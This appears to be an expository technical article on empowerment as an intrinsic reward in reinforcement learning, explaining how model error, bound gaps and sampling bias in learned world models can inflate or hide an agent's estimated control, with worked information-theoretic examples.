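# How empowerment estimates from learned world models fail

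## What empowerment measures and how it is computed from a learned model

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. The idea comes from information theory, and it treats the agent's action as a message and the world as the noisy channel that carries it. The more a later state reveals about which action the agent took, the more control the agent had. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (*Empowerment*, 2005) proposed the measure as a general utility function that would not need to be redesigned for each new task or body. Researchers have since used it as the only goal for simulated pendulums, bicycles and game characters.

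Empowerment depends on how the world responds to an agent's actions, which the agent seldom knows in advance. The agent usually learns a world model, which predicts future states from a state and actions, and computes its empowerment inside that model. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, notes that the result is only the agent's approximation of its own empowerment, since the actual value depends on its body and the world around it.

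### Information, capacity and control

Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. Four equally likely outcomes carry 2 bits of entropy, and a certain outcome carries none. The mutual information between an action $A$ and a later state $S'$ is the part of that uncertainty which knowledge of the action removes:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

An agent faces one of three panels, each with four buttons and four lamps, and presses each button equally often. On the working panel, each button lights its own lamp. On the dead panel, nothing happens. On the random panel, each press lights one of the four lamps at random.

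| Panel | $H(S')$ | $H(S' \mid A)$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The lamps on the random panel vary exactly as much as those on the working panel, but the agent controls none of that variation.

Mutual information also depends on how often the agent presses each button, which is a fact about habits and not about the panel. To remove it, Klyubin and colleagues took the largest value that any pressing habit could give. The conditional distribution of outcomes given actions, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, is the channel. The distribution over actions that one varies, $\omega(a \mid s)$, is the source distribution. The maximum of the mutual information over all sources is the channel's capacity, and empowerment is that capacity, starting from a given state $s$:

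$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega}\ \sum_a \omega(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \log \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_b \omega(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,b)}$$

Empowerment is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In most applications, $a$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $s'$ is the state $n$ steps later, where $n$ is the horizon. On each of the three panels, pressing all buttons equally often maximizes the mutual information, so their empowerment is 2, 0 and 0 bits.

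In a deterministic world the second entropy is zero, because the action fixes the outcome. Empowerment is then the largest possible entropy of the outcome, which equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculates this for an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put. The agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, so with five steps it can reach 61 cells and its empowerment is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits.

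Because the definition requires outcomes to be distinguishable, empowerment counts only influence that shows up in whatever one chooses as the outcome. When the researchers added a box that the agent could push and see, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell now left the box in different places. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor but left the physics unchanged, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere.

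Maximizing over action distributions can change the result substantially. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If all actions are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats, which is close to no control at all. The capacity is 0.69 nats, the logarithm of two, because the agent has two distinct outcomes to choose between.

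### One step of Blahut-Arimoto

With noise in the channel there is generally no closed formula for the best source. For discrete actions the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a uniform source and repeats a single update:

$$\omega_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{\omega_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{d(a)}}{Z}, \qquad d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \ln \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s')}$$

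Here $p_{\text{old}}(s')$ is the probability of each outcome $s'$ under the old source, and $Z$ rescales the new probabilities so that they sum to one. The term $d(a)$ measures how much the outcomes of action $a$ differ from the average outcome. The update raises the probability of actions with distinctive results and lowers the probability of actions whose results other actions also produce.

Suppose the panel is miswired so that buttons 1, 2 and 3 all light lamp 1 and only button 4 lights lamp 4. Under uniform pressing, lamp 1 lights three quarters of the time and the mutual information is 0.81 bits. For each of the first three buttons, $e^{d}$ is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3; for button 4 it is 4. Multiplying by the old probability of 1/4 gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. Dividing these by their sum, 2, gives the new source: 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Both lamps now light equally often, and the mutual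 information is exactly 1 bit, the capacity. One update from a uniform start is enough when there is no noise; otherwise the algorithm has to repeat the update until the value stops changing.

The algorithm needs the outcome distribution of every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so five actions over three steps make 125 sequences. In Jung and colleagues' version, the work per update grows with the square of the number of sequences.

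### Potential control and exercised control

The source distribution is used to calculate empowerment, and the agent need not follow it when acting. An agent that always presses button 1 on the working panel sends no information, yet its empowerment there is 2 bits because it could press the others. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes empowerment as a property of the state, the dynamics and the set of actions, not of the agent's policy. A separate method must therefore choose the actions. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, list two usual options. The agent can look one step ahead and take the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment, or a reinforcement learner can use empowerment as its reward.

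Much recent work replaces action sequences with skills. A skill is a policy selected by a code $z$: the agent draws a code, follows the policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ that belongs to it, and can react to what happens on the way. The channel then runs from the code to the later state. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, take up a distinction that Capdepuy had drawn earlier and define two quantities:

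$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s) = I^{\pi}(Z;S_+ \mid s), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s)$$

$S_+$ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. Effective empowerment is the information that one particular set of skills carries about $S_+$. Potential empowerment, the counterpart of the original definition, is the most that any set could carry. In the paper's example, a hiker exercises control by walking down one of many trails on a mountain, and acquires it by climbing to the peak, where all the trails start.

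On the working panel, a set of two skills ("press 1" and "press 2") has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, while the potential empowerment is 2 bits. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the information carried by a trained skill set as a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment, and trains a second policy to seek states where the bound is high. A low score in such a system may come from a state with few options, or from skills that have not yet been trained to use the options there.

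### From data to a reward

Jung and colleagues computed empowerment from a learned model in steps that are easy to follow. They recorded triplets of state, action and next state, and fitted Gaussian processes to them, a regression method that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. For sequences of several actions, they chained one-step predictions together. They then sampled future states from the model and used averages over these samples to replace the sum in $d(a)$, which is an integral for continuous states. They used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to maximize over sources. The agent scored the predicted successor of each available action, adding a bonus for successors about which the model was uncertain, and took the action with the highest score. When the researchers used the true dynamics instead of a learned model and left out the bonus, the same procedure swung a pendulum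 upright and balanced it there, although they had not specified that goal.

Enumeration is infeasible for high-dimensional or continuous actions. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) instead trained a decoder $q(a \mid s,s')$, a neural network that predicts the action from the starting state and the outcome. They used the average of $\log q(a \mid s,s') - \log \omega(a \mid s)$ as their estimate, which is a variational lower bound on the mutual information, provided the average is taken over the true distribution. They trained the source $\omega$ and the decoder jointly by gradient ascent, and trained a separate policy to visit states with a high estimate.

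Their algorithm uses the world model twice, first to generate the states that the policy would visit, and then to generate the results of the source's actions from each of those states. An error in the model can thus distort both a state's score and the route that appears to lead there.

Some researchers estimate empowerment without a learned model. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, preferred to average over outcomes executed in the real environment because accurate models were hard to learn. By contrast, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, train on a fixed dataset without further interaction. Their final estimator samples future states from learned distributions and scores the samples with those same distributions, so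 it uses no executed outcomes after training.

### Three terms in the error

Four quantities lie along the way from the world to the final estimate. Let $C(s)$ be the capacity of the true channel and $\hat{C}(s)$ the capacity of the model channel. Let $B(s)$ be the value that the chosen bound would reach in the model with unlimited samples, and $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s)$ the number that the program returns. Then

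$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) - C(s) = \underbrace{\hat{C}(s)-C(s)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{B(s)-\hat{C}(s)}_{\text{bound gap}} + \underbrace{\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s)-B(s)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The model error can be positive or negative. If the model represents outcomes in a learned code instead of the original state, the error also includes the effects of distinctions that the code omits or adds.

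The bound gap is never positive. For a fixed source, both Belikov and Karl et al. show that its size equals the average divergence between the decoder and the true distribution of actions given the outcome. A suboptimal source or skill set adds a further shortfall. Blahut-Arimoto leaves practically no gap when run to convergence. Sampling error, like model error, can be positive or negative.

Suppose an agent presses each button of the random panel once, and four different lamps happen to light. The chance of this is 24 in 256, or about 9 percent. A model that treats these outcomes as deterministic maps each button to its own lamp, so its capacity is 2 bits, while the true capacity is 0. If a mediocre decoder recovers 1.5 of those bits and sampling error adds 0.1, the estimate is 1.6 bits. This is the sum of a model error of +2, a bound gap of −0.5 and a sampling error of +0.1. The variational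 bound still holds as a lower bound on the information in the model channel, but it does not limit how far the estimate can exceed the agent's actual control over the panel.

Jung and colleagues encountered two of the three terms in practice. When they chained predictions, they passed on only the mean of each step, which they noted tends to understate the variance of the final state. The outcomes of different actions then overlap too little, so the actions can look easier to tell apart than they are. They judged this effect negligible at their horizons of three to five steps. Sampling error, however, visibly changed the behaviour of their simulated bicycle, which started upright but already tipping at 20 degrees per second. It stayed up when tipping to one side and fell when tipping to the other, though nothing in the dynamics explained the difference. With more samples, it balanced from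 both starts.

Because empowerment estimates are noisy, an agent that chooses the state with the highest estimate tends to choose one whose estimate is too high (the selection effect).

### What it means for an estimate to track control

Whether an error matters depends on the use of the number, and at least three standards are in play.

An estimate tracks control in **value** if it is close to the true capacity in bits, which is necessary for reporting how much influence an agent has. It tracks control in **ranking** if it orders states correctly, which is enough for choosing between two states that the agent can reach with certainty. It tracks control in **direction** if a change that raises the estimate, such as a policy update, also raises true empowerment. A learner that improves by small steps depends on this.

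An empowerment estimate can be close to the true value and still rank states wrongly. Near an immovable box, the five-step values that Klyubin and colleagues computed range only from 5.86 to 5.93 bits, so an error of a tenth of a bit can change the ranking. Even exact values may not favor any state. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of 100 steps in a small maze, every cell is reachable from every other, so all cells have the same empowerment. They also describe a pendulum for which a higher limit on motor power reversed the order of some states, so that hanging at the bottom became attractive. Even when the dynamics are known, the correct ranking therefore depends on the chosen horizon and set of actions.

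When outcomes are uncertain, estimates that rank states correctly can still lead a learner to a worse policy. The dead, miswired and working panels are worth 0, 1 and 2 bits. A policy that always reaches the miswired panel therefore averages 1 bit, while one that reaches the working panel 40 percent of the time and the dead panel otherwise averages 0.8 bits. Estimates of 0, 0.5 and 2 bits rank the panels correctly but give the first policy 0.5 bits and the second 0.8, so a learner that compares the two will choose the second.

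When empowerment is used as a reward, how much the estimation error varies across states matters more than how large it is. In the formulation of Ji and colleagues, the acting policy maximizes the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t \mathcal{E}(s_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, gives later rewards less weight. If every estimate is too high by the same amount $c$, the sum rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. This holds only if the agent can't influence when episodes end. Otherwise, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative one rewards it for stopping early. If the estimates are instead wrong by a constant factor, the error is harmless only when empowerment is the sole reward. When there is also a task reward, the factor changes the balance between the two.

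An error $e(s)$ in the estimate adds $\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t)$ to the objective. If the error differs between states, this term acts as a second reward for visiting states where the estimate is too high. Suppose the agent is between a working panel and a random one. If the estimate is 1 bit too high at both, it is 3 bits at the working panel and 1 bit at the random one. Four buttons can give at most 2 bits, so 3 is impossible, but the agent still walks to the working panel. If the estimate is exact at the working panel and 2.1 bits too high at the random one, the agent walks to the random panel and stays there, pressing buttons that do nothing.

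## How errors in the learned model create or hide control

Capacity depends only on how well actions can be distinguished by their outcomes. A model of the working panel that swaps lamps 1 and 2 is wrong about half the buttons, but it still gives each button its own lamp, so its capacity is the correct 2 bits. A model that predicts lamp 1 for every button is right about one button in four, and its capacity is 0. The model error $\hat{C}(s)-C(s)$ therefore depends on whether the model keeps the right distinctions. A false distinction separates outcomes that are the same in the world, which adds control that the agent doesn't have. A lost distinction merges outcomes or states that differ, and usually hides some of the agent's control.

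### False distinctions

A model that learns the effect of each action separately can create false distinctions between actions. Jung and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian process for every pair of action and state variable, and trained each one only on transitions where the agent took that action. Two actions with identical effects therefore have different training data, so the model predicts slightly different outcomes for them.

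The effect of an error in the predicted mean depends on the scatter that the model predicts around each outcome. Suppose two levers both move a cart by 5 cm on average, with a random scatter of 1 cm. If an agent pulls each lever ten times, the two sample means will typically differ by about 0.45 cm by chance. If the model predicts the correct scatter, the two predicted distributions overlap almost completely and the capacity is about 0.04 bits. If the model predicts a scatter of 0.1 cm, the same gap is 4.5 times the scatter and the capacity is 0.95 bits. The true capacity is 0 because the levers have the same effect. An error in the variance can therefore distort the estimate far more than an error in the mean. Chaining only the mean predictions, as Jung and colleagues did, introduces such an error because it understates the variance.

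Walls are a second source. Most regression methods assume that nearby states respond alike to the same action, and at a wall they don't. On the open grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps. Beside a long wall it can reach 36, and in a corner 21. A model that has smoothed the walls away gives the same answer in all three places:

| Position | True five-step empowerment | Empowerment without the walls |
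|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits |
| Beside a wall | 5.17 bits | 5.93 bits |
| In a corner | 4.39 bits | 5.93 bits |

The corner gains 1.54 bits of spurious empowerment, and the estimate no longer gives the agent any reason to leave it.

Smoothing also causes errors at contact with objects, where it can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a gripper can advance 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm towards a box 2 cm away, and the outcome is the position of the box. Only the longest advance moves the box, by 1 cm, so there are two outcomes and the empowerment is 1 bit. The best straight-line fit to these four cases predicts displacements of −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 cm. Treating the line as exact gives each action a different outcome, so the estimate is 2 bits. Treating the line's misfit as Gaussian noise blurs the four predictions together, and the estimate falls to about 0.8 bits. Salge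 and colleagues make this objection to a fast approximation that treats the dynamics as locally linear with Gaussian noise. Empowerment is good at picking out places where a new option suddenly appears, such as a box within reach, and the approximation makes that change look more gradual.

The data may also lack examples of some actions. If the agent has only ever pressed button 1, a model can predict anything for the other three without raising its training loss, so its capacity can lie anywhere between 0 and 2 bits. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, describe errors in both directions in models that generate video from a robot's actions. A model trained on successful demonstrations may show the task going well whatever the action, which hides control. It may also produce implausible futures for unfamiliar actions,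 and if these differ from action to action, the empowerment estimate includes control that does not exist.

A Gaussian process typically gives a wide, uninformative prediction far from its data, which lowers the empowerment estimate. Jung and colleagues deliberately reversed this effect with an exploration bonus that moved the score of an uncertain successor state towards the logarithm of the number of action sequences, the highest value empowerment can take. The score is useful for exploration, but it no longer estimates control at poorly known states.

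### Chance outcomes that look like control

A model can also predict chance outcomes as if the actions caused them. For example, if it memorizes the result of a single press of each button on the random panel, its capacity is the logarithm of the number of different lamps that lit.

| Different lamps lit | Probability | Capacity of the memorized model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 32.8% | 1 bit |
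| 3 | 56.3% | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 9.4% | 2 bits |

The average is 1.41 bits, but the true value is 0. The error grows with the size of the panel. With 100 buttons and 100 lamps, about 63 different lamps will light, so the memorized model has a capacity of about 6 bits. Salge and colleagues warn of the same effect when continuous outcomes are sorted into many narrow bins. If each bin holds only a sample or two, every action tends to have its own outcome, and empowerment reaches its maximum in every state.

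More presses reduce the error but do not remove it. Suppose the agent presses each button 25 times, and the model uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. The frequencies for the four buttons will differ a little by chance, and any difference between them shows up as influence in the mutual information. Because mutual information can't be negative, these chance differences never cancel out.

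To first order, with $A$ actions, $Y$ outcomes and $N$ samples in total, the average excess is

$$\frac{(A-1)(Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits.}$$

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives a proof of the bias result, in nats, but *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) already treated the bias as well known.

The formula follows from the fact that an entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average, by about $(Y-1)/2n$ nats for $n$ samples. On the random panel, the entropy of the lamps is computed from all 100 presses, so it is too low by 3/200, or 0.015 nats. The entropy given the button is computed from 25 presses per button, so it is too low by 3/50, or 0.06 nats. Mutual information is the first entropy minus the second, so it comes out too high by 0.045 nats, or about 0.065 bits.

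That figure is for a uniform source. Empowerment takes the maximum over sources, which can only raise the value further, because the maximization gives more probability to the buttons that happened to produce the most unusual frequencies.

The 2026 paper proposes subtracting the expected bias, but the right correction depends on the state. On the working panel, one press of each button already gives the correct estimate of exactly 2 bits, so subtracting 0.065 bits after 25 presses per button would introduce an error. According to *Ranking by Dependence*, the product $(A-1)(Y-1)$ applies if every combination of action and outcome occurs in the data, but only 4 of the 16 combinations can occur on the working panel. The condition also fails on the random panel after one press per button, where the formula gives a bias of 1.62 bits and the actual average under a uniform source is 1.32 bits.

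For a fixed number of outcomes, the bias depends mainly on the number of samples per action, which seriously limits estimates for long action sequences. On the open grid, the 125 possible three-step sequences can lead to 25 cells. If the cell reached were purely random, an estimate that counted the results of whole sequences would need about 172 trials of each sequence, or about 21,500 in total, to reduce the bias to 0.1 bits. Learning one-step predictions and chaining them avoids most of these trials, because each state has only five actions to learn, but errors in the single steps accumulate.

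A neural network does not store a table of frequencies, and it can share what it learns between similar states and actions. It can still memorize, however, and the formula doesn't say by how much. The bias here also comes from the data behind the world model. Drawing more imagined outcomes from the finished model has no effect on it. (Networks that estimate mutual information directly have a variance problem of their own, which a later section covers.)

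### Lost distinctions

A model can hide control by treating different states as one. Suppose four working panels each have their buttons wired to the lamps in a different rotation, so that button 1 lights lamp 1 on the first panel, lamp 2 on the second, and so on. An agent that knows which panel it faces has 2 bits of empowerment. If the model merges the four panels, each button appears to light each lamp a quarter of the time. The model's predictions then match those for the random panel, and the capacity is 0.

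Salge and colleagues give the general rule, which they credit to Capdepuy. Let $R$ be the full state, and let $K$ be a coarser description that groups states together. If the model has the right average channel for each group, then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathcal{E}(K) \le \mathcal{E}(R)$$

where $\mathcal{E}(R)$ is the average empowerment over all states, $\mathcal{E}(K)$ is the average over groups, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{free}}$ is the value when the model lumps everything together. Merging states therefore never raises the average.

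A model that merges states can still overestimate empowerment in a particular state. Suppose it merges a working four-button panel with a dead one, and the agent meets each half the time. Every button then appears to light its own lamp with probability one half and otherwise do nothing, a channel with a capacity of 1 bit. The model assigns this value to both panels, although the true values are 2 bits for the working panel and 0 for the dead one. The average is still correct, but an agent that uses empowerment to choose between states would overvalue the dead panel and undervalue the working one. Learned state representations can merge states in the same way, as the next section discusses.

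A model can also lose the distinctions between actions by predicting too much uncertainty. Belikov points out that a predictor with a single peak, faced with several separate outcomes, puts its mean between them and spreads its probability widely. For example, an agent moves one unit left or right and is then placed at random in one of two rooms, centered at −10 and +10. A move to the right ends at −9 or 11, and a move to the left at −11 or 9. The final position always reveals the action, so the empowerment is 1 bit. A Gaussian model with the correct mean and variance for each action has means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 10, which gives an empowerment of about 0.007 bits.

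Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, ran into this problem in an experiment with a similar layout. After each action, chance moved their simulated agent to the corresponding point in one of four rooms. They trained skills with an existing empowerment algorithm, once with the true simulator and once with a simulator that the agent had learned as a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates samples from a compressed code. They then measured the information that the finished skills carried about the final state:

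| Environment | True simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, with an object to carry | 8.7 nats | 1.8 nats |
| Randomly changing background image, with an object to carry | 6.0 nats | 3.2 nats |
| Mountain car (deterministic) | 6.1 nats | 6.0 nats |

The loss appeared in the random environments but not in the deterministic one. Levy and colleagues attribute it to inaccurate learned dynamics, which distorted the measurements of skill diversity, and they note that variational autoencoders have difficulty modeling outcomes that fall into separate clusters. The figures measure the skills after training, so they include the effect of bad estimates on learning but can't be used to determine whether the estimates during training were too low or too high.

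Salge and colleagues observe that uncertainty in a model lowers the empowerment it assigns to a state, and they leave open how to separate states that are truly random from states that the agent doesn't know well. The rotated panels show why this is hard. If the agent faces a single working panel and doesn't yet know which of the four wirings it has, its prediction for each button is uniform over the lamps, exactly as for the random panel. A single predictive distribution therefore can't distinguish the working panel, whose wiring a few presses would reveal, from the random panel, which no number of presses would make predictable.

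Keeping several models instead of one helps only in part. If four models each represent a different wiring, averaging their predictions and then computing the capacity gives 0, while computing each model's capacity and averaging the results gives 2 bits. For a working panel with unknown wiring, 2 bits is correct. But four models that had each memorized a different set of presses on the random panel could produce exactly the same predictions as those four, and the correct answer for that panel is 0. Disagreement between the models is a sign that the agent needs more data, but it doesn't measure how much control the agent has.

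### How far a small error can move the capacity

Suppose a model is nearly right about every action. One way to measure its error for an action is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's outcome probabilities and the true ones. If the distance is $d$, the model's probability for any event is within $d$ of the true probability.

Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof of a known bound on how much entropy can change over such a distance. With $Y$ possible outcomes and $d$ no larger than $1-1/Y$, two entropies differ by at most

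$$B(d) = d\log(Y-1) + h(d)$$

where $h(d) = -d\log d - (1-d)\log(1-d)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $d$. The idea of the proof is to draw one outcome from each distribution in such a way that the two agree as often as possible, which is with probability $1-d$. For someone who knows one of the outcomes, the only uncertainty about the other is whether it agrees, which contributes at most $h(d)$, and which of the remaining $Y-1$ outcomes it is if it doesn't, which contributes at most $d\log(Y-1)$.

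A bound on capacity follows in three steps:

1. Fix a source distribution. If the model is wrong by at most $d$ for every action, then the overall distribution of outcomes is also wrong by at most $d$. So $H(S')$ is wrong by at most $B(d)$.
2. The entropy of the outcome given each action is wrong by at most $B(d)$, so the average over actions, $H(S' \mid A)$, is too. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, so it is wrong by at most $2B(d)$.
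3. Take the source that is best in the model and use it in the world. It loses at most $2B(d)$, so the true capacity is at least $\hat{C}-2B(d)$. The same argument with world and model exchanged gives the other direction.

Hence

$$|\hat{C}(s)-C(s)| \le 2\,[\,d\log(Y-1)+h(d)\,]$$

With 1,001 outcomes and $d = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.36 bits.

Writing the mutual information in terms of the entropy of actions halves the bound. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(A) - H(A \mid S')$, and for a fixed source the first term doesn't depend on the model. *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (Alhejji and Smith, 2019) proves that a conditional entropy obeys the same continuity bound as an ordinary entropy, so the error in mutual information is at most $d\log(A-1)+h(d)$, with the number of actions in place of the number of outcomes. By a standard result, some optimal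 source uses no more actions than there are outcomes, so the capacity is wrong by at most $B(d)$, or 0.18 bits in the example.

In the worst case, the error equals this smaller bound. Suppose the model predicts that each of 1,001 actions leads to its own outcome, but in the world the agent slips with probability $d$ and lands on one of the other 1,000 outcomes at random. The model then overstates empowerment by exactly $B(d)$. If instead the model predicts these slips but they never happen in the world, the model understates empowerment by the same amount.

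The number of actions also limits the error. With four buttons and $d = 0.01$, the error can't exceed 0.10 bits, however many outcomes there are. So over a single step with few actions, an accurate model gives an empowerment estimate close to the true value.

### Errors over a longer horizon

When a model chains one-step predictions, small errors accumulate. Suppose each one-step prediction is wrong by at most 0.01 in total variation. The world and the model can then be run side by side, from the same state and with the same actions, so that at each step where their states still match, the probability that they diverge is at most 0.01. After 20 steps, the probability that they have diverged is at most about 0.18, or 0.2 if the errors are simply added. For $d = 0.2$ and 1,001 outcomes, the bound of $2B(d)$ is about 5.4 bits and the sharper bound is 2.7 bits, while the largest possible empowerment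 is just under 10 bits.

The next table applies the sharper bound to an agent on a grid, again with an error of 0.01 per step. The calculation assumes that the agent, in both the world and the model, stays within the cells it could reach on an open floor.

| Horizon | Cells | Largest possible empowerment | Largest possible model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 5 steps | 61 | 5.93 bits | 0.58 bits |
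| 10 steps | 221 | 7.79 bits | 1.25 bits |
| 20 steps | 841 | 9.72 bits | 2.66 bits |
| 40 steps | 3,281 | 11.68 bits | 5.64 bits |

Empowerment grows slowly with the horizon because it is a logarithm and the number of reachable cells grows only with the square of the number of steps. The possible error grows faster, roughly in proportion to the horizon. Going from 20 to 40 steps adds at most 2 bits of control and 3 bits of possible error.

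Ranking states requires an even more accurate model. In the earlier example with the immovable box, the five-step values differ by only 0.07 bits across the whole grid. To guarantee that the best and worst cells stay in the right order, the one-step prediction error would have to be no more than about 0.0004, or about one wrong prediction in 2,300 steps.

These are worst cases, and most models with the same $d$ will have smaller capacity errors than the bound allows. The capacity error reaches the bound only if the model's mistakes scatter probability widely and blur actions that would otherwise be fully distinguishable, and many mistakes do neither. For example, a model that always places the agent one cell too far east has a total variation error of 1, the maximum, but its capacity on an open floor is exactly right. Errors also need not accumulate. On the panels, the lamp depends only on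 the last button, so a mistake about an earlier press doesn't affect the final outcome. The world and model can also converge again after diverging if the system settles back to the same path after a disturbance, but they won't if it amplifies disturbances.

The bound is therefore of little use for predicting the error of a given model. It does show that a model accurate over one step may be inaccurate over twenty, which is a reason to choose the shortest horizon at which the states of interest differ in true empowerment. An agent that needs to detect a box five steps away needs a horizon of at least five steps. A longer horizon is worth using only if its benefit outweighs the added error.

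Longer time steps can partly solve this problem, because the agent looks equally far ahead with fewer predictions. Jung and colleagues held each action constant for four simulation steps in their bicycle and acrobot experiments to keep the number of action sequences manageable. They used the true dynamics there, but the same approach would reduce the number of successive predictions in a learned model. However, each prediction would cover a larger change, which can be harder to predict accurately. Salge and colleagues report that longer steps made their linear approximation of a pendulum worse.

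### Why a low prediction loss is not enough

The training loss for a world model usually measures its average error in predicting the next state. Empowerment depends on how predictions differ between actions, and those differences may contribute little to the loss.

With a logarithmic loss, a perfect model that takes the action into account has an average loss of $H(S' \mid A)$, and the best model that ignores the action has an average loss of $H(S')$. Ignoring the action therefore raises the loss by exactly the mutual information between action and outcome, computed for the actions in the data.

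Suppose an expert at the working panel presses button 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and divides the remaining presses evenly among the other buttons. A model that ignores the buttons has a loss only 0.097 bits per prediction higher than a perfect model's, but the capacity computed from it is 0 bits instead of 2. If the panel also has a screen that shows ten random bits, the total loss is 10.1 bits for the model that ignores the buttons and 10 bits for the perfect one, a difference of 1 percent.

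The same problem arises when error is measured in total variation. A model that always predicts lamp 1 is wrong for only 1 percent of the expert's presses. But the source that maximizes mutual information on this panel is uniform, and under that source the model is wrong 75 percent of the time. The continuity bound requires a small error under the sources that matter for capacity, which a small average error over a dataset does not guarantee. An agent that seeks states with high empowerment estimates adds a further mismatch, because it may reach states where the model has little data.

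*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of how strongly video models' prediction error depends on the action. The researchers gave each model the actions from a different clip. On familiar kinds of data, the pixel error rose by 98 to 102 percent in one experiment and by 62 to 77 percent in another. On unfamiliar data, it rose by only 20 to 26 percent. The models clearly used the actions, but outside the training distribution, most of the error was present even with the correct actions. In the test on unfamiliar data, the substitute clip came from the same task, so its actions may have resembled the correct ones, which would also make the rise smaller.

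The gap between a learned model's predictive accuracy and its usefulness for decisions can also appear outside empowerment. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on planning with learned models had also found that the two can differ.

Bateman and colleagues propose a score that isolates the part of the prediction that depends on the action. Let $\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)$ be the model's prediction, and let $\hat{p}(s' \mid s)$ be the same prediction averaged over the actions of some evaluation policy. The score is

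$$\hat{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat{p}(s' \mid s)}\right]$$

where the average runs over executed outcomes. It measures how much better the model predicts what really happens when it has the action than when it does not. Bateman and colleagues prove that the score can't exceed the true mutual information between action and outcome under the same policy. The capacity of the model channel contains the same ratio, but there the average runs over imagined outcomes, and no such limit applies.

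The random panel shows how much the model's own capacity can differ from its score on executed outcomes. Suppose each of the four buttons lit a different lamp when the agent tried it, and the model now gives each button a 97 percent chance of lighting its remembered lamp and a 1 percent chance of lighting each of the others. The model's own capacity is 1.76 bits. On executed outcomes, with all buttons equally likely, the score is −3.0 bits, which means that knowing the button makes the model's predictions much worse.

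In a simulated four-room maze, Bateman and colleagues trained 36 models on datasets of nine sizes from four kinds of behavior. The score correlated almost perfectly ($r = 0.979$) with how accurately the models reproduced the maze. This correlation is encouraging but not very surprising, because the maze is deterministic and fully visible, and both measures largely reflect whether the model predicts the right next cell for each action. The score depends on the chosen policy and is not an estimate of capacity.

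Their second environment, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block, gives more direct evidence about what kind of data a model needs. A weak imitation policy chose the actions, and the researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how much of the robot's pusher its predicted video showed in the right place. A model trained on 3,000 expert demonstrations scored 0.27, and one trained on 300,000 scored 0.28. A model trained on the 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes from an agent that sought out rarely visited states and informative actions scored 0.49.

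Without the agent's preference for informative actions, the score was still 0.48, so that preference was not essential to this result. The additional episodes helped more in some cases than in others. When a different policy pushed the block away from its target, the model with 300,000 demonstrations still predicted the block's position better, at 0.28 against 0.20. But a hundredfold increase in expert data had taught the model almost nothing about how the pusher responds to actions that the experts did not take.

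## Learned state representations and the scale at which outcomes count as different

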